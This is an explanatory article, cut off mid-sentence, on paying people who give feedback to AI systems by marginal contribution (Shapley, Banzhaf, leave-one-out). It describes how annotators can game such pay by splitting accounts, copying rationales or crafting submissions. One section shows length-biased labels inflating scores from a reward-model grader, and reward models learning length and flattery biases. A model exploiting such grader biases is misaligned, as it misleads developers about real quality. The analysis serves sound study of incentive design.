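# How people can game pay based on marginal contribution when they supply feedback to AI systems

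## How pay by marginal contribution works

Pay by marginal contribution divides money among people who work on a shared result, based on how much each person's contribution improves it. Game theorists have studied such rules since the early 1950s. Since 2019, computer scientists have applied them to the data that trains machine-learning systems, and the same arithmetic could set pay for people who judge and criticise the output of AI systems. However, people who know the rule can change what they submit to collect more.

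### The feedback that people supply

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developer then adjusts it using human judgments. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, people rank several of the model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, the developer combines the rankings where more than one person judged the same output. Third, the developer uses the combined rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores any output. Fourth, reinforcement learning changes the first model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

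For NVIDIA's dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered judgments from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Two contractors managed these people. For each comparison, three to five of them independently marked which of two answers to the same prompt was better, and by how much, on a scale from −3 to 3, then explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. The team averaged the three marks that agreed most closely, but discarded the comparison if those three lay more than two steps apart. This left 40,476 comparisons.

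The written explanation, or rationale, is the reason a person gives for a judgment about an AI system's output. It carries information that the mark alone lacks. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human expert preferred the second of two answers and gave four reasons. The first answer left out the product's name, used hashtags, and broke the limit once the hashtags were counted; the second failed to mention playing in advance, which the user had asked for. OpenAI's o3-mini picked the same answer as the expert but gave none of the four reasons, while the larger o3 gave three. The researchers then trained a reward model with a reward that multiplies the score for the verdict by the score for the reasons, so a right verdict with wholly wrong reasons earns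 nothing. The share of human reasons that the model recovered rose from 25% to 37%.

Few datasets contain rationales, because good ones are expensive to collect (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*). Developers therefore try to get more use out of the few they have. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 60,000 comparisons, only 12,000 of which came with human critiques. They used those critiques to teach an auxiliary model what a sound critique of the other 48,000 should cover.

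Rationales can also inform a judge, meaning a language model that a firm prompts to grade other models' outputs, without retraining it. Databricks' *MemAlign* gives the judge a memory of general guidelines and worked examples drawn from people's comments. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) uses a similar method. When the judge errs, an expert writes a correction, and a language model turns it into one reusable rule and one example. At Databricks, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues used only about 50 labelled examples to bring nine judges closer to human experts. On the three dimensions where the judges had been furthest off, their error fell by 74% to 89%. One person's rationale is noticeable in a pool of 50 but nearly undetectable in a pool of 40,000, and any scheme that pays for individual improvements has to account for that.

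### Putting a number on one rationale

Suppose a firm runs an AI judge and asks two reviewers, A and B, for one rationale each. A's rationale alone raises the judge's accuracy on a set of test cases by 6 percentage points, and B's alone raises it by 4. Together they raise it by 8 rather than 10, because the two rationales contain some of the same information.

These figures, together with zero for no rationale, make up a value function $v(S)$, which gives the quality of the result when the firm uses only the submissions in the set $S$. Li and colleagues in effect measured a coarse value function when they held their 60,000 comparisons fixed and supplied critiques for none, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 of them. Results improved as the number of critiques grew. Paying individuals requires the same kind of measurement in much finer detail.

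The marginal contribution of submission $i$ to a set $S$ is the change in value when $i$ joins:

$$MC_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

A's marginal contribution is 6 if A submits first and 8 − 4 = 4 if B has already submitted. B's is 4 if B submits first and 8 − 6 = 2 if A has already submitted. A payment rule has to specify which of these numbers counts.

The leave-one-out score takes the last one. It is the submission's marginal contribution to the set of all the others, where $N$ stands for the full set of submissions:

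$$LOO_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

A gets 4 and B gets 2. The total is 6, but the judge improved by 8, so 2 points of improvement go unpaid. Careful work can also earn nothing under this rule. If the filter in *HelpSteer3-Preference* discards someone's mark as the outlier among five, removing that mark doesn't change the final label, so its leave-one-out score for that comparison is zero.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, averages a submission's marginal contribution over all orders in which the submissions could arrive. There are two orders in the example. If A comes first, A adds 6 and B adds 2. If B comes first, B adds 4 and A adds 4. A's average is 5 and B's is 3. For $n$ submissions the formula is:

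$$Sh_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\; MC_i(S)$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

The Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of voting power, ignores orders and averages equally over all subsets of the others:

$$Bz_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} MC_i(S)$$

With two reviewers, the only subsets to consider are the empty set and the other reviewer, so the Banzhaf value is again 5 for A and 3 for B.

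| What the firm pays for | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each rationale alone | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out score | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Raw Banzhaf value | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The overlap between the two rationales is worth 2 points (6 + 4 − 8). If each reviewer is paid what their rationale is worth on its own, the overlap is paid for twice. Under leave-one-out scoring, neither reviewer is paid for the overlap, and under the Shapley value, each is paid for half of it.

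All three formulas are semivalues, which are payment rules that average marginal contributions with weights depending only on the size of the set joined. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) gives a convenient way to compare them using $\beta(k)$, the probability that a submission joins a set of $k$ others, with every set of that size equally likely. For the Shapley value, $\beta(k) = 1/n$, so every size gets the same weight. For the Banzhaf value, $\beta(k) = \binom{n-1}{k}/2^{n-1}$, so middle sizes get the most weight because there are more subsets of those sizes. The leave-one-out score puts all its weight on $k = n-1$. With ten reviewers, the contribution a rationale makes on its own has a weight of 1/10 in its Shapley value and 1/512 in its Banzhaf value.

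Banzhaf values and leave-one-out scores need not add up to the value created, so a firm with a fixed pot can rescale them to fit. Scores are "raw" as computed and "normalized" after rescaling. In the example, normalized leave-one-out pay would be about 5.33 for A and 2.67 for B. The distinction matters a good deal for manipulation because, once a firm rescales, everyone's pay depends on everyone else's score.

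### Substitutes and complements

A's and B's rationales are substitutes: each is worth less when the other is there. The general condition is diminishing returns. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, write it as

$$MC_i(S) \geq MC_i(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T,$$

for every submission $i$ outside $T$. Mathematicians call a value function with this property submodular. Complements follow the opposite pattern, and each is worth more when the others are there. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) defines both relative to a particular decision problem, so two rationales that overlap for one judging task may be complements for another.

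The advertisement case shows how this can happen with written feedback. The first slogan in the losing answer has 95 characters without its hashtags and 119 with them. Suppose one reviewer tells the judge to count characters instead of trusting an answer that looks short, and another tells it that hashtags count. The judge needs both remarks to find that the slogan is over the character limit.

Pure complements make leave-one-out pay unaffordable. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the extreme case, in which the whole group creates some value and any smaller group creates none. Suppose three reviewers' rationales together raise accuracy by 8 points but do nothing unless all three are present. Removing any one reviewer removes the whole gain, so each has a leave-one-out score of 8, and the firm owes pay for 24 points when accuracy rose by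 only 8. The Shapley value pays each reviewer for 8/3 points, because in a random order each has a one-in-three chance of arriving last and completing the set. The raw Banzhaf value pays each for 2 points, because only one of the four subsets of the other two reviewers contains both. That totals 6 points, so 2 go unpaid.

When submissions are substitutes, leave-one-out pay errs by paying too little rather than too much. In any order of arrival, the marginal contributions add up to $v(N)$. With diminishing returns, a submission's marginal contribution is smallest when it arrives last, and that is its leave-one-out score. Leave-one-out pay therefore adds up to at most $v(N)$. In the extreme case, if two reviewers independently explain the same flaw equally well, each scores zero because the firm would still have the other's explanation.

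Real data contains both substitutes and complements. The gain from one more training example usually shrinks as the training set grows, which suggests that the examples are substitutes. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes complements, such as the two halves of a translation pair. Both observations concern training data. Whether rationales are substitutes or complements depends a lot on how the firm assigns the work. They are likely to overlap if it asks three to five people to explain the same comparison, and more likely to be complements if it asks specialists about different parts of a hard problem.

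### Why the Shapley value appeals to someone setting pay

Game theorists usually justify the Shapley value by four axioms, conditions that a fair division ought to meet. It is the only rule that meets all four for every value function.

Symmetry requires equal pay for two contributors who would add the same amount to any set of the others. This is easy for an employer to defend, because pay doesn't depend on a reviewer's name or on when a rationale came in. The null player axiom sets pay at zero for a submission that adds nothing to any set, so the firm does not buy filler. Linearity requires that pay for the sum of two value functions equal the sum of the pay for each, $\varphi_i(v+w) = \varphi_i(v) + \varphi_i(w)$. If the firm tests its judge on medical and legal questions and adds the two scores, it can work out pay for each part separately and add the results, which gives the same pay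 as using the combined score.

Budget balance, which game theorists call efficiency, requires payments to add up exactly to the total value created:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \varphi_i = v(N)$$

A firm that promises 100 dollars per point of accuracy owes A and B exactly 800 dollars in total. It doesn't go over budget or keep any of what the reviewers earned.

Budget balance is also the axiom that researchers dispute most. Without it, the other three allow the whole family of semivalues. *Beta Shapley* (2021) and *Data Banzhaf* (2022), two influential papers on valuing training data, both drop it. *Beta Shapley* argues that machine learning doesn't need it, because multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the total but not the ranking. *Data Banzhaf* adds that many uses, such as finding bad data, need only the ranking. This argument is good for cleaning a dataset but weak for payroll,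 where the amounts matter. A firm can normalize another semivalue to match its budget, but normalized pay generally doesn't obey linearity, so the firm can no longer rely on calculating pay for separate parts and adding it up.

The axioms give people a reason to choose the Shapley value only if they already accept the axioms. James Zou, a computer scientist quoted in Stanford HAI's *Quantifying the Value of Data* (2021), therefore goes too far in calling it the one split "where everyone is happy and no one complains." Reviewer B, whose rationale would have been worth 4 points to a firm without Reviewer A, may still think 3 points is too little.

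### Data Shapley

The use of the Shapley value for training data dates from 2019, when Ghorbani and Zou proposed it in *Data Shapley* as a way to value each example in a training set. They explained the reasoning more informally in *What is your data worth?* (2019). The same year, Jia, Dao and colleagues suggested using it to share profits among people who supply data, in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*.

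Ghorbani and Zou give the example of a developer who trains a model to predict heart disease from the medical histories of a thousand patients. Somebody has to decide what to pay each patient. The players are the patients, and $v(S)$ is the test accuracy of a model trained only on the records in $S$. A record's value therefore depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and everybody else's records. If the developer tests the model on predicting the age of onset instead of whether a patient falls ill, the payments change too.

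The paper's original argument mistakenly omits budget balance, a condition that bears directly on pay. The paper lists three conditions, corresponding to null player, symmetry and linearity, and states that they determine the formula up to an arbitrary constant. It also criticizes the leave-one-out score for failing them. But the leave-one-out score and the Banzhaf value both satisfy all three. Adding budget balance determines the formula and sets the constant to $1/n$. Shapley's own list also had three conditions, but the first, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, combines budget balance with the null player condition.

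Exact calculation is practical only for small groups, since 20 contributors form more than a million subsets and each subset requires its own trained model. Ghorbani and Zou's approximation puts the records in a random order, adds them one at a time, retrains the model after each addition, and measures how much each record improves the score. It repeats this for many orders and averages the results. Once the score is within a set tolerance of the full dataset's score, the procedure stops retraining and gives the remaining records in that order zero credit.

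The paper's experiments supported using the scores to measure quality. Mislabelled examples tended to receive the lowest values, and inspecting data from the lowest value upwards found the errors sooner than using leave-one-out scores did. The paper also valued the contributions of 22 British health centres to models that predict cancer. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre received a clearly negative value. The paper suggests that its patients differed from the general population: age, the strongest predictor elsewhere, did not separate the sick from the healthy there. Nothing suggests that Nottingham had done anything wrong. A firm that pays by Shapley value would have to charge such a contributor or round the score up to zero, and rounding up breaks budget balance.

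Ghorbani and Zou valued medical records, images and health centres. Their formulas can be extended to human rationales unchanged once a firm can say what $v(S)$ is for a set of rationales, but their experimental results may not hold for rationales.

### The fixed list of players

Every axiom above takes the list of players as given. Symmetry compares player $i$ with player $j$, and budget balance sums over $N$, but neither defines who or what counts as a player. The players are obvious when hospitals sign a contract, but people who submit rationales through online accounts decide for themselves how many players enter the formula and what each one holds. Burnat and Davidson start from the observation that a payment rule for data affects what people submit, how they divide it and under whose name it appears.

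Contributors can manipulate this pay in three ways. In splitting, a contributor divides one submission between several accounts, which can raise their total Shapley pay when the parts are complements. In copying, a contributor submits the same rationale more than once, or resubmits somebody else's, perhaps reworded, and collects a share for each copy. In crafting, a contributor writes a submission to score well on the particular test that defines $v$, whether or not it makes the judge better at its real work.

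## Measuring what each annotator adds to a language model

A developer has to measure each annotator's marginal contribution before paying for it. Retraining a language model for every subset of submissions would cost too much, but researchers have found two shortcuts for preference feedback, the marks that people give when they compare two answers. One estimates Shapley values for whole datasets, and the other approximates leave-one-out scores for single comparisons. Nobody has yet shown that either shortcut works on written rationales.

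### Shapley values from nine training runs

A developer with nine sources of preference data could train on 511 different combinations of them. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, valued nine sources with only nine training runs. The sources came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several scored answers to each, and the prompts were grouped by origin. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer counted as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. A language model gave those scores, so the study valued datasets rather than human annotators.

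The shortcut depends on a particular way of training. The team used no reward model at this stage. It adjusted the language model directly, so that preferred answers became more likely relative to a fixed reference copy. After training on one source, it made the result the new reference and moved on to the next source. If every stage reaches the exact optimum, a source changes the relative log-probability of any two answers by the same amount, whichever sources came before it. The changes therefore add up. For a set $S$ of sources, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

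$$\hat{s}_S(x,y) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S} \big[\log \pi_i(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_i$ is the model trained on source $i$ alone. Suppose the original model finds two answers equally likely. Source A alone shifts the log-probability gap by 2 towards the first answer, and source B alone shifts it by 3 towards the second. With both sources the gap is 1 in favour of the second answer, and nobody had to train a model on both.

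To compute $v(S)$ from the scores, the team sampled 16 candidate answers to each prompt from the original model. For each set of sources, it picked the candidate with the highest score, had a separate reward model grade it, and averaged the grades over all prompts. With values for all 512 sets, including the empty one, the team could compute each source's exact Shapley value in the reconstructed game.

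Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so the team checked its reconstructions against models it had actually trained on three, six and nine sources. The tests covered four fairly small language models and used 512 comparisons held out of training. The errors never exceeded twice the difference between training runs that varied only in random seed. Developers usually pool their data and train once, which the theory does not cover. On the smallest model, pooled and sequential training gave different results on 1.3% to 3.0% of the comparisons.

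This accuracy may be enough for nine large datasets, but it is less reassuring for setting individual annotators' pay. One annotator among thousands changes the model far less than a dataset does, and a developer can't justify a difference in pay based on an effect smaller than the variation between random seeds. The formula also rewards duplication, which the paper doesn't discuss. Each source adds its own change, so entering the same source under two names shifts the model's scores twice as far.

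The team repeated the valuation with three reward models as graders: Skywork-Reward-V2, GRM and UltraRM. They call the results broadly consistent. Sources with a large positive value under one grader tended to keep a positive value under the others, and several stayed near zero under all three. But in the main results, two sources of chat data, ShareGPT and UltraChat, stood apart from the rest under UltraRM. The team plots these values but reports no correlation between the three rankings, so the results support only the loose conclusion that the choice of grader rarely turns a valuable source into a worthless one but can change how much more one source earns than another. UltraRM comes from the same project as UltraFeedback, which makes it the least independent of the three graders. Tamine and colleagues do not test whether that explains the difference.

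### Leave-one-out scores without retraining

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where researchers used them in the 1970s to study how much single observations affect an estimate. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. Instead of deleting a comparison and retraining, they calculated how fast the trained model would change if that comparison counted for slightly more. For comparison $i$, the influence is

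$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i .$$

The last term, $\nabla \ell_i$, is the gradient of the training loss on comparison $i$ with respect to the model's parameters. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the whole training loss, and its inverse converts that gradient into a change in the parameters. The first term shows how this change affects the loss on a validation set, a group of comparisons that the developer trusts and keeps for testing. A positive influence means that the comparison makes the reward model worse.

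The link to leave-one-out scores takes one more step. In a training set of $n$ comparisons, each has a weight of $1/n$, so deleting one means lowering its weight by $1/n$. If $v$ is the negative of the validation loss, then

$$LOO_i \approx -\frac{\mathcal{I}_i}{n}.$$

A comparison with an influence of +30 in a training set of 15,000 therefore has a leave-one-out score of about −0.002. The approximation uses a rate of change, which is exact only for tiny adjustments, to estimate the effect of removing a comparison completely. Its derivation also assumes a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks don't have.

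Inverting $H$ is infeasible for a large model. Min and colleagues replaced the inverse with an approximation built from the gradients and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 comparisons took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the error may grow with the size of the model, and that checking it against exact influence scores would take too much computation at this scale. They therefore judged the method by whether it found bad labels.

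Researchers trained reward models on 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset in which people had marked the more helpful of two answers. In one copy of the data they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favour flattering ones. The validation sets contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was concise and 171 in which it was free of flattery. They judged each scoring method by how often it rated a flipped label as more harmful than an unflipped one, where 0.5 is guessing. Influence functions scored 0.8 for length and 0.711 for flattery, while the other methods scored about 0.6.

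The team then looked for errors in the original, unflipped data. People reviewed the 100 comparisons the method rated most harmful and 100 chosen at random.

| Sample | Wrong label | Right label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful by influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

This is a good result for cleaning a dataset, since a reviewer who starts with the flagged comparisons finds errors more than three times as fast. But the flags are a poor basis for docking pay, because more than a third of the flagged labels were right and the people who gave them would have lost money for correct work.

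A second experiment used influence scores to improve a non-expert's labelling. The researchers simulated an expert, Alice, who labelled 432 comparisons, and a non-expert, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Both saw the same human ratings of each answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted them differently. Alice gave correctness a weight of 1.04 and verbosity a weight of −0.33, for example, while Bob began with one of five worse sets of weights. The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and used Alice's comparisons as the validation set. They then fitted a classifier to separate Bob's helpful comparisons from his harmful ones, and adjusted his weights accordingly. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. Two simpler methods of choosing which comparisons to learn from made Bob's labelling worse.

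No human annotators took part in that loop, and the simulation assumed that novices and experts rate correctness the same way, which may not be true of real people. Still, Bob's scores revealed enough about Alice's weights to move him towards them, though he never saw them. If Bob's pay depended on those scores, he would have a reason to copy Alice's preferences even where he thought she was wrong.

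### Who controls the yardstick

Both methods measure contributions to performance on whatever the developer chose to test. When Min and colleagues took their validation set from a different dataset, the detection score fell to 0.620. Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that many such choices are equally defensible and that a dishonest valuer can pick one that favours particular contributors.

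In one example, a company fits an ordinary regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records and splits the profit by Shapley value. The regression is undefined for any set of fewer than 100 records, so the analyst could use a different method for those sets or declare them worthless. The choice doesn't affect the model the company uses, but it can change the payments. Leave-one-out scores avoid this problem because they never use such small sets.

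*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and Heymann, 2025) provides a measure of how far the values of data points would shift if the value function changed. A developer can use it to find out how fragile its rankings are.

In Diehl and Wilson's argument, the person who sets the measure does the gaming. Contributors could also do it if the developer grades results with a reward model trained on the feedback it is paying for. No published experiment appears to have tested this, but an example shows how it could work. Suppose contractor C's annotators favour long answers, and their feedback lowers the real quality of the language model's answers by 2 points but raises their length score by 6. The reward model, trained on the same pool of labels, gives length a weight equal to the share of labels that favour it and gives quality the remaining weight.

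| Share of the grader's labels that favour length | C's measured contribution |
|---|---|
| 0% | −2.0 |
| 10% | −1.2 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 40% | +1.2 |

C does the same harm in every row, but at 40% C gets paid for it. One annotator in a pool of thousands has almost no influence on the grader, but a contractor may supply a large part of the data, as with *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and many annotators may share a habit without coordinating.

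The obvious remedy is to build the grader from the judgments of people whose pay doesn't depend on it. This need not cost much, since Min and colleagues could still detect biased labels with a validation set of 50 comparisons. However, a small validation set gives a few people a great deal of power over everyone else's pay. It is also easier to learn and tailor submissions to.

### Annotators who want to change the model

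Some annotators may care more about how the model behaves than about what they earn. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this motive without payments. In its model, each of $k$ annotators compares $n$ pairs of answers. An annotator values an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a private weight, and usually picks the answer with the higher total. The developer estimates each annotator's weights from these choices and trains the model to maximize average satisfaction. An annotator can lie by choosing answers as though their weights were different. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by lying, whatever the others report.

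Existing methods fail this test, as an example from the paper shows. The example has two features, here called accuracy and warmth. Answer $a$ scores ½ on both, while answer $b$ scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on warmth. Labeller 1 cares only about accuracy and labeller 2 only about warmth. If both are honest, $a$ has a total value of 1 and $b$ has ¾, so the developer trains the model to give $a$. Now suppose labeller 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy. Their reported value for $a$ falls to 0, which lowers its total to ½, so the developer trains the model to give $b$ instead. The lie raises labeller 1's satisfaction from ½ to ¾ and cuts labeller 2's from ½ to 0.

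The paper's main theorem shows how much ruling out such lies can reduce average satisfaction. On a scale where the best achievable average is about 1, any strategyproof method with $k$ labellers falls short of that best by at least $(k-1)/k$ in the worst case, no matter how much data it has. It therefore achieves at most $1/k$ of the optimum, which is a fifth with five labellers and a hundredth with a hundred.

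The proof treats training as an election in which the possible answers are the candidates. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or only ever choose between two fixed candidates. Following one labeller fails badly when all the others want the opposite, and choosing between two fixed answers fails when everyone finds both nearly worthless.

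This result describes the worst case, and an extra assumption avoids it. If the developer can adjust each feature of the model's average behaviour independently, within some range, it can use the median of the labellers' weights for each feature. (The example above breaks this condition, because the model can gain accuracy only by losing warmth.) If three labellers put weights of 1, 2 and 5 on warmth, the median is 2. If the third reported 50 instead, the median would still be 2, while the average would jump from about 2.7 to 17.7.

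The developer has to estimate the weights from noisy marks, which leaves some room for lying. The paper's algorithm guards against this by assuming the least favourable weights that fit the data. With $d$ features, and leaving aside logarithmic factors and how well the comparisons cover possible behaviour, its guarantees are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{loss of satisfaction} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} .$$

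If there were ten times as many labellers, each would have to judge a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the last term of the second guarantee from growing.

Other work finds the same incentive in different models. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that, in its model, standard training on pooled labels is strategyproof when people always mark the answer they prefer. When labels are noisy, how often someone picks an answer reveals how strongly they prefer it, so people can gain by exaggerating. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that annotators become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers.

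Paying by marginal contribution may not remove this motive. Suppose the developer in the example could measure everyone's true satisfaction. Labeller 2's marks alone are enough to select $a$, so an honest labeller 1 has a leave-one-out score of 0. If labeller 1 lies, total satisfaction falls from 1 to ¾ and the score becomes −¼. But if the developer rounds negative scores up to zero, labeller 1 earns nothing either way, so the payment doesn't discourage lying.

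### Paying for monitored quality

A developer can also pay for careful work instead of measuring contributions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this approach with a principal-agent model, in which an employer (the principal) hires someone (the agent) whose effort it can't see. The annotator gives each comparison proper attention with probability $\eta$ and otherwise marks an answer at random. Raising $\eta$ takes effort. The developer chooses a contract, and the annotator then chooses the $\eta$ that suits them best.

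The company needs a signal of $\eta$. It can ask an expert to label some of the same comparisons and count how often the two agree, or it can show the annotator some comparisons twice and count how often they agree with themselves. In both cases, the chance of agreement is

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2},$$

where $c$ measures how informative the check is. With repeated comparisons, $c = 1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ allows for careful people who change their minds. With an expert, $c$ depends on how clear-cut the comparisons are, because careful people often disagree about close ones.

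Suppose 70% of careful annotators, and 70% of experts, would choose the first of two answers. Then $c$ is only 0.16 for the expert check. An annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful four times out of five agrees 56.4% of the time. With repeated comparisons and $\delta = 0.02$, the same two annotators match their own earlier answers 99% and 89.2% of the time, respectively. By the paper's measure, each repeated comparison gives the company about 96 times as much information as each expert check.

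Liu and colleagues estimate that, on three of the four real datasets they examined, even an ideal expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels to judge one annotator reliably. For someone who produces 1,000 labels a week, that is a tenth to a half of the week's work. A company that can pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling instead.

The paper compares two contracts. A binary contract pays a base wage plus a bonus if enough of the checks agree. A linear contract pays in proportion to the agreement rate. The benchmark is what the company would achieve if it could observe $\eta$ directly. Imperfect checks cost the company money because annotators dislike risk and want compensation for the chance that bad luck will cut their pay. With $n$ checks, each carrying information $\mathcal{I}$, the shortfall from the benchmark shrinks at these rates:

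$$\text{binary: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}\,n \log n}}, \qquad \text{linear: } \frac{1}{\mathcal{I}\,n}.$$

Halving the shortfall takes about twice as many checks under a linear contract and nearly four times as many under a bonus. No other kind of contract can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than a linear one. If annotators didn't mind risk, a suitable linear contract would match the benchmark with any number of checks. These results come from theorems and simulations, so they don't show how paid annotators would respond.

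Under these contracts, an annotator's pay doesn't depend on how much their work overlaps with anyone else's. Annotators can still game the contracts, which are based on a model where careless people choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either will agree with themselves every time and collect full pay. Min and colleagues set out to detect this same length bias.

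Paying for consistency could also change what the model learns about harm if it drives away the most inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators have no settled opinion on the questions they answer. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

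Monitoring is also possible when annotators check an AI system's work instead of judging from scratch. In the model in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), an annotator's effort equals the audit rate multiplied by the bonus, so a 10% audit rate with a bonus of 5 units produces effort of 0.5. The paper also simulated annotators who responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the designer expected, and found that they worked less but kept checking.

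All of this concerns choices between two answers. An annotator can easily repeat a choice, but two explanations of it may give the same reason in different words or give different reasons that are both sound. A company paying for explanations this way would need a way to decide when two of them agree.

### What developers pay for in practice

Published accounts describe screening and spot checks. When OpenAI recruited annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, it looked for people who agreed with its researchers and treated 75% agreement as a soft minimum, according to Coyne. It also graded candidates' answers to sensitive prompts. Because this screening determined who got the work, candidates had a reason to guess what the researchers would say.

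In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) write that annotation currently relies on an honour code or laborious checks by experts. They propose paying annotators a bonus for doing well on golden questions, which are comparisons that have a near-certain answer but look like all the others. In an experiment on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, these questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than standard attention checks did.

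*Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes the scheme closest to pay by marginal contribution. Annotators would sell datasets at prices based on how much each dataset improves the buyer's model. The most a buyer will pay depends on what the new data adds to the data it already has, and on its remaining budget. A seller who arrives late with overlapping data would therefore earn less than one who came early. The paper tests the scheme in simulated markets for data on mathematics, medical diagnosis and physical reasoning.

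None of this research documents a working pipeline that pays people for rationales by Shapley value or leave-one-out score. Private arrangements could exist, since Zhang and colleagues describe prices in the data market as opaque. They may be uncommon, though, because developers mix each annotator's labels with other people's and often with AI-generated data, and *How Humans Help LLMs* calls it nearly impossible to judge one annotator reliably from the finished model alone.

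## Splitting one contribution between several accounts

Suppose two reviewers give feedback on the advertising slogan that exceeds a 100-character limit once its hashtags are counted. Reviewer A tells the judge to count characters and reject anything over 100, and Reviewer B tells it that hashtags count. The judge catches the error only when it has both rationales, and catching it is worth 600 dollars to the firm. Each reviewer's rationale is the second to be added, and so completes the pair, in half of the possible orders, so each reviewer receives 300 dollars under the Shapley value.

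Now A opens a second account. One account tells the judge to count the characters in every slogan, and the other tells it to reject any slogan over 100 characters. Each instruction is useless without the other. The judge now needs three submissions, and each arrives last in a third of the orders, so each earns 200 dollars. A collects 400 dollars and B only 200, although B has changed nothing and the judge is no better. The manipulation gain is the total pay after a manipulation divided by the pay when honest. For A, it is 4/3.

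Game theorists call this a unanimity game, because nothing has any value until everyone has joined. With $n$ contributors, each honest contributor earns $1/n$ of the total. If one of them splits into $k$ accounts, there are $n+k-1$ accounts with equal pay, and the splitter holds $k$ of them. The gain is therefore

$$G = \frac{k/(n+k-1)}{1/n} = \frac{nk}{n+k-1},$$

which exceeds 1 whenever $n$ and $k$ are both at least 2. With ten contributors, two accounts multiply pay by 1.82 and five accounts multiply it by 3.57. In very large groups the gain approaches $k$, because a few extra accounts hardly reduce what each account earns.

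### An impossibility theorem

Burnat and Davidson turn the two-person example into a theorem. They consider two properties that a firm might want from a payment rule:

1. Every reported account receives exactly its Shapley value, calculated with the reported accounts as the players.
2. No contributor can raise their total pay by replacing one account with several.

No rule has both properties. A rule with the first property must pay A 1/2 in the honest game and must pay each of the three accounts 1/3 after the split. A then receives 2/3 and gains by splitting, so the rule lacks the second property. The value function in this example takes only the values 0 and 1 and never falls when someone joins, so the conflict remains even if the firm's value function is that simple.

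The impossibility proof works for any rule that satisfies symmetry and budget balance, although the result as stated covers only one rule, because its first property fixes every payment. All the accounts in the example are interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal pay, and budget balance requires the payments to add up to 1. A therefore receives 1/2 before the split and 2/3 after it. To rule out this kind of splitting, a firm has to give up budget balance, treat some accounts differently from others that contribute the same, or stop using accounts as the players.

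### Semivalues without budget balance

The other semivalues give up budget balance. In a unanimity game, an account adds value only when it joins all the others, so only one of a semivalue's weights matters. Let $w_m$ be the weight for joining all $m-1$ others when there are $m$ accounts. In the two-person example, Burnat and Davidson's formula for the gain from splitting into $k$ accounts is

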